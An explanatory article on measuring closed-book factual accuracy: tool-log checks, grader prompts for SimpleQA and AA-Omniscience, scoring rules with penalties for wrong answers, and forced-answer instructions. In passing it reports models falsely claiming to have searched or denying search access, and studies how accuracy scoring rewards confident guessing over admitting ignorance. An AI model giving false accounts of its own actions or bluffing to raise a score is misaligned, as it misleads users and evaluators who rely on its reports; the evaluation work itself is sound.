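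*ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a page on a personal website, reports that the model never searched for static facts or trivial maths in the runs that used the API log. But in Kale's tests, GPT-5-mini averaged slightly more than one search per static question. Kale's questions about obscure officeholders and dates were probably harder to answer from memory. A tester who leaves a search tool attached on a benchmark like SimpleQA should expect the model to use it often.

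### Comparing the request, the log and the response

To check a model's claim about search access, the tester needs the harness to save three records for each question. The first is the complete request, including the system prompt, the tool list and any limit on searches. The second is the tool log, which is the structured record of tool calls and results that the API returns with the answer. The third is the model's final text.

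*ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* compares the model's own account of what it retrieved with the log, and recommends the log for measurements that others will cite. The model's account is useful only for learning what the model treats as retrieved. OpenAI's API can include the list of sources for each search in its response if the developer requests it.

| Search tool in the request | Search in the log | What the model wrote | Finding in a closed-book run |
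|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | "I can't look this up" | True disclaimer, keep as a non-answer |
| No | No | "I searched and found no record" | False claim, keep as a non-answer and count it separately |
| Yes | No | "I can't browse the web" | False denial, remove the tool and run the question again |
| Yes | No | "I searched and found no record" | False claim, remove the tool and run the question again |
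| Yes | Yes | Anything | Not a closed-book response, discard it and run the question again without the tool |

The tester should check the log for every question, because a model can search without mentioning it in its answer. If the log shows a search but the request included no search tool, another part of the system has added the tool, and the tester should stop the run until the cause is clear.

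An empty log is evidence only if the logging works. The tester can check this by attaching the search tool and asking a few questions like those in Kale's dynamic set. Searches should appear in the log. When the tester removes the tool and asks the same questions again, the searches should disappear, and so should most of the correct answers, since the model can't have learned them in training.

Whether a claim is true can also depend on when the model makes it. Kale allowed two searches per question, and GPT-5-mini used both on 98 of the dynamic questions. If a model says after its second search that it can't search again, it is right, even though the request includes a search tool.

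Users of a chat product can rarely make this check because they can't see the full request or the complete log. Published prompts are a poor substitute because Anthropic doesn't publish every version. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, Claude described in detail when it would use the tool, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The description may well have come from unpublished instructions, though it would look invented to someone who had only the published prompt. Similarly, a screenshot of a chatbot denying that it can search doesn't establish whether the denial is true unless it also shows whether search was switched on.

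## Grading non-answers and hedged answers

The tool log shows whether a model searched, and the grader determines whether its response counts as an answer. The harness puts the question, the reference answer and the response into a long fixed prompt of rules and worked examples, and the grader returns one letter: A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted.

### Guesses after a disclaimer

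Wei and colleagues wrote the original grading prompt, and Haas and colleagues revised it for SimpleQA Verified. Both versions explain the labels mainly through one question, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children (Malia and Sasha). One of the not-attempted examples begins "Without researching the web, I cannot answer this question" and adds that Obama has two children. That is true, but the response doesn't name them, so it doesn't answer the question.

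If a response contains both a disclaimer and a guess, the grader should judge the guess. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct. A response that suggests the name James and recommends checking a current source is incorrect. By the same rules, a response that says it has no search access and then gives a birth date for Mohammed Racim is correct if the date is right and incorrect otherwise.

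Some of the examples are less intuitive. If a model says it doesn't know the names of Barack Obama's children but adds that he has three, the answer is labeled incorrect because he has two, though many people would call it an abstention with a stray error. "Barack Obama does not have any children" is also incorrect, so a reply that no Algerian artist called Mohammed Racim existed should count as a wrong answer. "I cannot find any information" about him would be not attempted. With numbers, one word can change the label. If the reference answer is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect and "around 100k" is not attempted.

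The two prompts differ on responses that offer several candidate answers. Wei and colleagues include an example response that gives three possible pairs of names, one of them right, and label it incorrect. Haas and colleagues include almost the same response but label it not attempted.

### How Google found the hard cases

Haas and colleagues looked for responses that the original grader labeled inconsistently. They collected answers to SimpleQA Verified from several models and had the grader label each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0. A higher temperature makes a model pick less likely outputs more often. If a grader picks one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, the split at 2.0 is 75 to 25, so ten grades will usually include both labels. The researchers then read the responses on which the ten grades disagreed most.

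They found four recurring patterns. Two concerned correctness. Some answers were right but added information or corrected the question, and others gave numbers that were nearly right. The other two concerned whether the model had answered at all. Some replies claimed that information was missing, like the one about Juan Guzmán, and others were soft refusals. In one soft refusal, a model was asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, for which the reference answer is seven. It replied that the show never gives an exact number but makes clear that it was a long time.

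This test takes little effort and needs no human labels until the last step, but it only finds responses that the grader labels inconsistently. If the grader gives a response the same wrong label all ten times, no one reads that response. Haas and colleagues don't report how often the grades disagreed, or whether their new prompt reduced the disagreement.

They made three changes that affect hedges and non-answers:

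- Only the part of the response that directly answers the question counts. The grader should ignore anything else unless it contradicts the reference answer.
- A response may mention several candidates, but it has to commit to one of them in the end, and the grader judges that one. Without a commitment, the response is not attempted.
- The not-attempted examples now include more styles of non-answer, such as "I cannot find any information" and a complaint that "the provided text" doesn't cover the question.

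The second change was meant to stop models from benefiting by listing guesses. Such a list was already graded incorrect under the original rules, so the new label is more lenient wherever a wrong answer is penalized more than an abstention. However, graders can probably apply it more consistently.

The acceptable ranges for numbers replaced a general rule about significant figures. They changed the grade for a response of 8,333 UN volunteers from incorrect to correct, where the reference answer was 8,282. On the same 1,073 questions and with no change to the model, the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions, from 56.5% to 58.4%.

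### AA-Omniscience's fourth label

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-book benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its grader uses four labels, including an extra one, "partial answer", for responses that are accurate and nearly complete but have the wrong level of detail. For example, if the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is a partial answer.

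Their definition of "not attempted" covers refusals, empty responses, and statements that the model doesn't know or needs "more context or tools". A response that claims no search access and gives no answer therefore counts as not attempted, as it does in SimpleQA Verified.

The two prompts treat hedged answers differently. In one example from Jackson and colleagues, the question is who proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and the reference answer is the philosopher Carl Ginet. The model responds that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The response is labeled "not attempted", and the reason given is the admission of ignorance, not the number of candidates. By that reasoning, a single guess after "I don't know" should get the same label, though the prompt has no example of one.

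The table applies both sets of rules to five invented responses about Racim's date of birth, 24 June 1896. The labels are based on the wording of the prompts, and a real grader might assign different ones.

| Response | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd need to search the web to answer this." | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "I don't know, but my best guess is 24 June 1896." | Correct | Probably not attempted |
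| "I don't know, but my best guess is 3 March 1898." | Incorrect | Probably not attempted |
| "Either 24 June 1896 or 24 June 1898, I'm not sure which." | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "June 1896." | Incorrect | Partial answer |

If a model habitually writes "I don't know, but my best guess is", SimpleQA Verified would grade its guesses as right or wrong, but AA-Omniscience might not. A tester who switches from one benchmark to the other could mistake this difference in grading for a change in the model's caution.

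The last row is the least certain. Haas and colleagues label the answer "Malia" incorrect when the question asks for both children, which suggests that an incomplete date is incorrect too. But if the model names Malia and admits that it isn't sure about the other child, they label the answer "not attempted". Jackson and colleagues also leave some uncertainty about how to grade close numbers. They count 28.1 million as a partial answer when the reference is 28 million, but 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million.

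### Other graders under the same names

Some scores reported as "SimpleQA" don't come from either of the SimpleQA prompts. *Cortex* (2026), a study of storing documents in a model's weights, grades SimpleQA using a prompt with a few lines and no examples. It counts incomplete answers as incorrect and answers too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. According to its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *simpleqa* (2026), a harness in the Go programming language, uses a verbatim copy of OpenAI's grading prompt, but the copy omits both examples of a single wrong guess with a hedge. Comparing two scores safely therefore requires checking the full text of both grading prompts.

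The choice of grader model also matters. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched human grading better than three alternatives, but they give no agreement rate. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis replaced that grader with GPT-5.6 Luna when Google retired it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index moved by less than a point when the grader changed in August. This is only mildly reassuring, because AA-Omniscience made up 12% of the index at the time, so a five-point shift in both of its components would have moved the index by only 0.6 points.

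Default settings in a harness can cause a model to grade its own answers. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* describes a ready-made version of the benchmark for Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In this version, the tested model is also the grader unless the tester names another. AISI's documentation page *model graded* describes a setting that prevents this.

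A low limit on output length can also make a model appear to decline a question. Inspect Evals found that GPT-5 nano's accuracy fell when the limit was 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A reasoning model may reach such a limit before it writes any answer, and AA-Omniscience's rules grade an empty response as "not attempted". The tester should count these cases as technical failures, because the output ended before the model could answer or decline.

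### What mislabelled non-answers do to a score

Suppose a model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 wrongly, and declines 400. The table shows the effect of 40 grading mistakes of one kind. Net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Grader's mistake | Accuracy | Accuracy given attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 40 non-answers labelled incorrect | 30% | 46.9% | −4 |
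| 40 right guesses labelled not attempted | 26% | 46.4% | −4 |
| 40 wrong guesses labelled not attempted | 30% | 53.6% | +4 |

When a grader confuses a wrong answer with a non-answer, the mistake affects only scores that treat the two differently. Epoch AI uses Google's grading prompt, but its main score is plain accuracy, which changes only when the grader misses a right answer.

The effect of mislabelling non-answers also depends on how often a model declines. Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 1.1%. Their accuracy given attempted was 54.1% and 55.9%, respectively. If the grader had labelled a tenth of each model's non-answers incorrect, Opus would have dropped to about 46% and Gemini would have stayed at about 56%, widening the gap from about two points to ten.

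These decline rates appear in a column headed "Hedged", which is easy to misread. The column covers every answer the grader labelled "not attempted" and excludes hedged answers that commit to one date.

### Auditing the grader by hand

Wei and colleagues read 100 responses with each of the three labels and disagreed with the grader on only two of the 300. In the same paper, the grader marked 56 of a person's 1,000 answers incorrect, and 15 of those 56 were grading errors. Fifteen errors in 1,000 is a low rate, but because the person was nearly always right, the errors made up over a quarter of the answers marked incorrect. The same can happen with the not-attempted label when a model rarely declines, so an audit needs to sample each label separately.

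A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside empty responses, and any grader reply that isn't one of the permitted letters.
2. Draw 100 random responses from each label, or all of them if there are fewer.
3. Grade every response ten times at a high temperature, as Haas and colleagues did, and put the ones with the most disagreement in a separate pile. This pile helps to improve the prompt, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate because it isn't random.
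4. Have two people label the responses independently, with the grading rules in front of them and an "unsure" option. Hide the grader's label and the name of the tested model.
5. For each label, work out how often the grader was wrong and scale that up to the whole run. If two of 100 sampled non-answers contain a right answer and the run has 650 non-answers, the grader has probably missed about 13 right answers, or 1.3 points of accuracy on 1,000 questions.
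6. If the errors share a style of response, add an example of it to the prompt, regrade every model and check a fresh sample.

Two errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, so a tester who wants to distinguish two models with similar scores will need to read a larger sample.

Human graders also disagree sometimes. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people checked the automated grades in a test of long-term memory. On a random sample, they agreed with each other on 92.7% of the answers that both felt able to judge, and with the automated grader on 92.9% and 90.6%. By that measure, the automated grader was about as reliable as another human grader.

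Reviewers can disagree about what counts as a refusal. In *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, human reviewers matched a rule-based label for refusals in 67 of 80 cases, and one reviewer accounted for eight of the 13 disagreements. Testers should therefore keep each reviewer's labels separate, because an apparent grader error may reflect one reviewer's definition of a refusal.

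An audit should also keep the blind labels on record after any discussion. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), the first author reviewed labels that differed from the automated grader's. The review moved the author's labels towards the grader's and away from those of a second person, who had labelled blind. Agreement between the two people on one sample fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. An audit that reports only the labels settled after such a review will overstate the grader's accuracy.

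## Choosing a scoring rule

Once the grader has labelled every response, a scoring rule turns the counts of correct, incorrect and declined questions into one number.

Let c be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, i the share it answers incorrectly and r the share it declines, so that c + i + r = 1.

| Score | Formula | What it measures | If the model declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
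| Accuracy | c | How many of the questions the model gets right | 0, the lowest possible score |
| Accuracy given attempted | c / (1 − r) | How often an answer is right when the model gives one | Undefined |
| F-score | 2c / (2 − r) | A compromise between the first two | 0, the lowest possible score |
| Net score | c − i | How far right answers outnumber wrong ones | 0, the middle of the scale |

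The F-score is the harmonic mean of the first two scores, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The reciprocals are 1/c and (1 − r)/c, which add up to (2 − r)/c, so the F-score is 2c/(2 − r). A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, which here is accuracy. Wei and colleagues proposed the F-score for SimpleQA, and recent work such as *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) still uses it.

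AA-Omniscience uses the net score multiplied by 100, with partial answers counting as zero. Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, not 81%.

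### SimpleQA Verified under four rules

In 2025 Haas and colleagues ran 13 models on SimpleQA Verified and ranked them by F-score. They did not report net scores, but these can be calculated from their other figures. All numbers in the table are percentages, except the net scores, which are percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Attempted | Accuracy given attempted | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
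| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 98.9 | 55.9 | 55.6 | +11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 94.6 | 53.8 | 52.3 | +7.2 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 99.3 | 52.0 | 51.9 | +3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 99.3 | 40.1 | 39.9 | −19.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 97.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 (0528) | 32.7 | 96.4 | 33.9 | 33.3 | −31.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 35.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 96.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | −41.3 |
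| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 | 24.6 | −5.8 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 96.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 | −50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 33.9 | 36.9 | 18.7 | −8.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.2 | 42.2 | 24.2 | 14.4 | −21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2 | 84.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 | −63.6 |

Claude Opus 4 comes ninth by accuracy, second by accuracy given attempted, seventh by F-score and fourth by net score. Its F-score is almost the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Flash gave 86 more right answers and 528 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions. Scoring the two models as equal in effect deducts only about a sixth of a point for each wrong answer. The net score deducts a full point, which puts Opus 44 percentage points ahead.

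Small differences in this table mean little. With 1,000 questions, Opus's net score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so +2.9 isn't clearly above zero.

### What Claude Opus 4 would gain by guessing

Suppose a tester makes Opus 4 answer the 64.5% of questions it declined. Whether its score goes up depends on the scoring rule and on how many of the new answers are right.

- Accuracy rises if even one guess is right.
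- The F-score rises if more than about 14% are right. With nothing declined, the F-score equals accuracy, so the model has to get from 19.2% to above 28.3%, and 9.1 is about 14% of 64.5.
- The net score rises only if more than 50% are right.
- Accuracy given attempted rises only if more than 54.1% are right, because that is its present level.

If 20% of the guesses were right, Opus's accuracy and F-score would both be 32.1%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Opus would also give 516 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and its net score would fall from +2.9 to −35.8.

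When Wei and colleagues proposed the F-score, they warned that it rewards guessing and showed that a guess with more than a 50% chance of being right always raises it. The break-even point is actually lower, at half the model's current F-score. That is about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and under 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so models with lower scores can gain from guesses that are less likely to be right.

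Accuracy given attempted has the opposite fault. A model that answers one question correctly and declines the other 999 scores 100%. This metric shouldn't be the main score unless the models have similar attempt rates.

### The argument that accuracy scoring causes hallucination

Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, with pointing out the flaw in the F-score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made a broader argument about accuracy. They published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

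Their argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

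Later training could teach the model to decline these questions. But developers choose and tune models partly by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. Whatever the model believes, its best guess has some chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank earns nothing.

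"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, while a reply judged fair despite containing made-up facts could score 5 or 6.

The Nature version gives an example from SimpleQA. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5 mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

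They also tested whether scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a fix for hallucination. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system returned "I don't know".

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Net score | Net score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | +43 | +52 |
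| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | +5 | +28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | +2 | +21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | +7 | +14 |

The check lowered accuracy but raised the net score for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

The mathematical step, that guessing can't lower accuracy, is correct. The claim that benchmark scoring keeps models hallucinating is harder to establish, because it depends on how developers use the scores, which neither version of the paper measures. The results of Haas and colleagues are some evidence against it. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about two thirds of the questions, which is hard to explain if Anthropic was training mainly for accuracy. OpenAI's own GPT-5 mini declined 59.6%. Accuracy scoring probably affects how developers train models, but it clearly isn't the only factor.

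OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, argues that improving accuracy will not eliminate hallucination, because some real-world questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. SimpleQA excludes such questions by design, so a model could in principle score 100% on it and still invent answers elsewhere.

### Deriving the penalty for a wrong answer

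The net score is one case of a more general rule. A right answer earns 1 point, a non-answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L.

Declining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile only if this expression is positive, which happens when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Suppose the tester wants answers only when the model is more than t confident. Setting L/(1 + L) equal to t and solving for L gives

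L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, which gives the net score. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the rule is plain accuracy. The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of 67%, but the Nature version has the right figure.

The tester can get the same ranking without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for a non-answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives back 1, 0 and −L. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their prompts because they think it is easier to understand. If a non-answer gets 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

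A model's total score, c − Li, is above zero exactly when its accuracy given attempted is above t. At a penalty of 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 was that accurate.

The penalty should depend on how much a wrong answer harms the user. A wrong drug dose could do far more harm than a wrong date in a pub quiz, and a benchmark of general trivia has no natural penalty between these extremes. Wei and colleagues admit that any fixed penalty is somewhat arbitrary. One way around this is to find the penalty at which two models' ranking changes. Their scores are equal when the penalty, L, is the difference in their shares of right answers divided by the difference in their shares of wrong ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, that is 8.6/52.8, or about 0.16, which corresponds to a threshold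 of 14%. Anyone who would rather have no answer than one with a 14% chance of being right should prefer Opus, so the exact penalty hardly matters for this pair.

### Rescoring SimpleQA with different penalties

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, September 2026) applied penalties of 1 and 2 to the results that Wei and colleagues published for eight models in 2024. Ravikumar did not rerun the models, so every change in rank comes from the scoring rule.

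| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Score at penalty 1 (rank) | Score at penalty 2 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
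| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o is second by accuracy but sixth at a penalty of 1, below Claude 3 Haiku, which got only about one question in 20 right. Ravikumar treats third to fifth place at this penalty as a tie, because the three scores are within 1.1 points of each other. At a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet takes first place and o1-preview drops to fifth.

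At a penalty of 2, the models rank exactly in order of fewest wrong answers, and Claude 3 Sonnet gave few because it attempted few questions. It was right on only 22.9% of those it attempted, against 47.0% for o1-preview. Its rank therefore doesn't show that it was the best of these models at judging what it knew. When every model is far below the threshold, almost any attempt loses points on average, so the rule mostly rewards not answering.

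### A model that never answers

A program that answers "I don't know" to every question scores zero at any penalty, which is higher than the scores of all eight models in Ravikumar's table. On SimpleQA Verified, it would rank fifth by net score, ahead of nine of the 13 models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested on AA-Omniscience. A score that ranks a useless program above most models seems flawed.

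Jackson and colleagues reply that the case is rare in practice. The lowest attempt rate among their models was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. Attempt rates can be lower on other benchmarks, so the case may be less rare there. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 33.9% of SimpleQA Verified, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 18% in Epoch AI's run.

Ravikumar defends the zero. If a user needs answers that are at least 67% likely to be right, and no model reaches that level on the questions it attempts, the user is better off using none of them. But Ravikumar agrees that readers learn nothing about capability from a leaderboard topped by a silent program, and proposes publishing scores across a range of thresholds, with the abstention rate beside them. Readers can then see the threshold above which each model is no longer worth using. In the 2024 results, four of the eight models beat the silent program at thresholds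 below 38%.

Comparing scores across thresholds also shows when a cautious model's lead is useful. Claude Opus 4 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA Verified at a threshold of about 57%, but both models score below zero there because Opus is right on only 54.1% of its attempts and Gemini on 55.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads at every threshold where either model scores above zero and is therefore worth using. But Opus leads Gemini 2.5 Flash from a threshold of 14% upwards and scores above zero until 54%, so its caution is useful between those thresholds.

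Another approach is to use a score that gives no credit to a model that always abstains or never abstains. *RevisitQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about short videos, divides its questions into ones the model should answer and ones where it should abstain. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the first group and the abstention rate on the second, so it is zero if either is zero. SimpleQA has no second group, because every question has an answer. A tester could add questions about invented people, but a model that recognizes an invented name may still guess when it can't recall a real person's birthday.

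The F-score also ranks the silent program last, which is an advantage. But it does so by penalising wrong answers only lightly, and the penalty changes with the model's own score.

### Telling the model about the penalty

If a tester subtracts points for wrong answers without telling the model, the model can't take the penalty into account when deciding whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". In their experiment, stating a penalty of 1 raised the net score of all four models. GPT-5 went from +5 to +18 and Grok 4 from +2 to +22, while Gemini 3 Pro gained only three points. The models mostly abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four did worse than a program that never answers.

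Other researchers have found weaker responses to stated penalties, or none. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 on three sets of questions, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The models answered nearly every question, even when the penalty made declining the better choice on most of them. Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold L/(1 + L) to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above, though all ten scores were still below zero.

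*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a more favourable result for Google's Gemma 27B. With no stated threshold, the model tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%, as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.63 points. When given a threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but it gave its confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have.

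*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a higher abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with the wording that Kalai and colleagues used. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point with that line, and slightly reduced it without the line. One model version made inconsistent choices on 40% of the questions, for example declining at a low threshold and answering the same question at a higher one.

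Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had eight billion or fewer, so the result may not carry over to the largest models. Even so, a tester who states a penalty should run at least two thresholds and check that the model answers fewer questions at the higher one. If it doesn't, the stated penalty is only encouraging the model to abstain in general, regardless of the threshold.

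Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A score under an open rubric shows how well a model follows a stated rule, but the model may behave differently in everyday use. The tester can instead send the question alone and apply the penalty afterwards, as Ravikumar did. This measures the model's default caution against a standard it was never given, which is reasonable if its users won't state one either.

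### Which score to report

Accuracy is the simplest score for a test of knowledge, and Epoch AI uses it, but it compares models fairly only if they attempt nearly the same share of the questions. A penalty score is better for testing how far users can rely on a model's answers, with the penalty fixed before the run so that nobody can choose one that favours a particular model. The F-score is mainly useful for comparison with older published results.

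Whichever headline score the tester chooses, they should also publish the shares of correct, incorrect and declined questions. Readers can use those three numbers to calculate every score in this section at any penalty. But the numbers don't show whether the model tends to decline the questions it would get wrong. A model that declines 300 questions at random can have the same three numbers as a less knowledgeable model that declines 300 it would have got wrong. Measures of this tendency, such as the Refusal Index, need a second run in which the model has to answer.

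## Instructions that tell the model to answer anyway

A forced-answer instruction is prompt text that tells the model to answer even when it is unsure. If every model follows it, no model loses points for declining to answer, and plain accuracy compares their knowledge more fairly. Epoch AI added such an instruction to its runs of SimpleQA Verified on 27 August 2026.

### Epoch AI's change of 27 August 2026

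Until then, Epoch AI had sent the models the questions with no added instruction. It scored the models by plain accuracy, as it still does. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, so it could score at most 36%.

Generality Labs, which helped to develop and test the new wording, recommended the change. Epoch AI chose the wording by testing 12 models on all 1,000 questions, with each of nine candidate instructions and with no instruction. That makes 120,000 responses if each model answered every version of each question once. Epoch AI then re-ran its models with the chosen instruction and retired the scores measured without one. Across the re-run models, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

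Epoch AI's note on the change doesn't give the decline rate for each wording, the text of the eight rejected candidates or the rule for picking the winner. If all nine candidates brought the decline rate close to zero, almost any clear request for a guess would work, but if only one did, a paraphrase could fail. Until someone publishes the comparison, copying the winning text exactly is safer than writing a new instruction.

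The note doesn't give the change in accuracy either. On average, models answered about 15 more questions in every 100, so the new answers added at most about 15 points to average accuracy. The real gain was probably much smaller, because models tend to decline questions they would get wrong. If a fifth of the new answers were right, they raised average accuracy by three points and the share of wrong answers by 12.

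Kalai and colleagues' experiment on the original SimpleQA gives a rough idea of how much a very cautious model gains. GPT-5 mini declined about 63% of the questions when asked them on their own, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8% when they told it to always give its best guess. If it stopped declining and its earlier answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the previously declined questions right. At that rate, Claude Haiku 4.5 would gain seven or eight points on SimpleQA Verified, though there is no particular reason to expect the same rate from a different model.

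### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified itself partly to get more scores for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. A model that declined most of the questions would have looked less capable than it was, and some of that error would have carried over into its ECI score.

It is hard to tell how much the new instruction changed the index. In an earlier Epoch AI dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro has an ECI of 155.07, with a range of 152.53 to 163.00. Epoch AI's page on the model now gives 156, which is well inside that range. Epoch AI also fits the index to all its data at once, so a model's value can shift when other models' scores change. Gemini is a poor choice for this comparison anyway because it had declined so few questions. A proper check would be to fit the index twice on otherwise identical data, once with the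 retired SimpleQA scores and once with the new ones, and compare the values for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The change may also increase SimpleQA Verified's weight in the index, because Epoch AI gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal about general capability. A capable model that declines most of the questions scores far below what its other results would predict, which makes the benchmark look noisy. Without the declines, SimpleQA Verified should fit the other benchmarks better.

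### What the wording tells the model

Epoch AI puts the instruction after the question. The table gives its full text, in order.

| Text | What it tells the model |
|---|---|
| "This is a guessing game, not a test." | A guess is a normal response here |
| "There's no penalty for being wrong," | A wrong answer costs nothing |
| "and an uncertain guess is far more useful to me than "I don't know"." | The user wants the guess |
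| "Give your single best guess." | One answer, not a list |

Calling the task a game may help because developers train models not to state things they aren't sure of, and in a guessing game a model can answer without claiming to be sure. This explanation is plausible but untested. Calling it a game is also not quite true, since the model is taking a test.

The statement about penalties is accurate for Epoch AI's score, but it would be false on AA-Omniscience, where a wrong answer subtracts a point. Testers who penalize wrong answers should therefore leave the statement out.

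The third part conflicts with Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, which calls an admission that the model can't answer "more desirable" than a wrong answer. A user who wants to know when a painter was born is better off with "I don't know" than with an invented date, but a tester who wants to know whether the date is in the weights learns very little from a non-answer.

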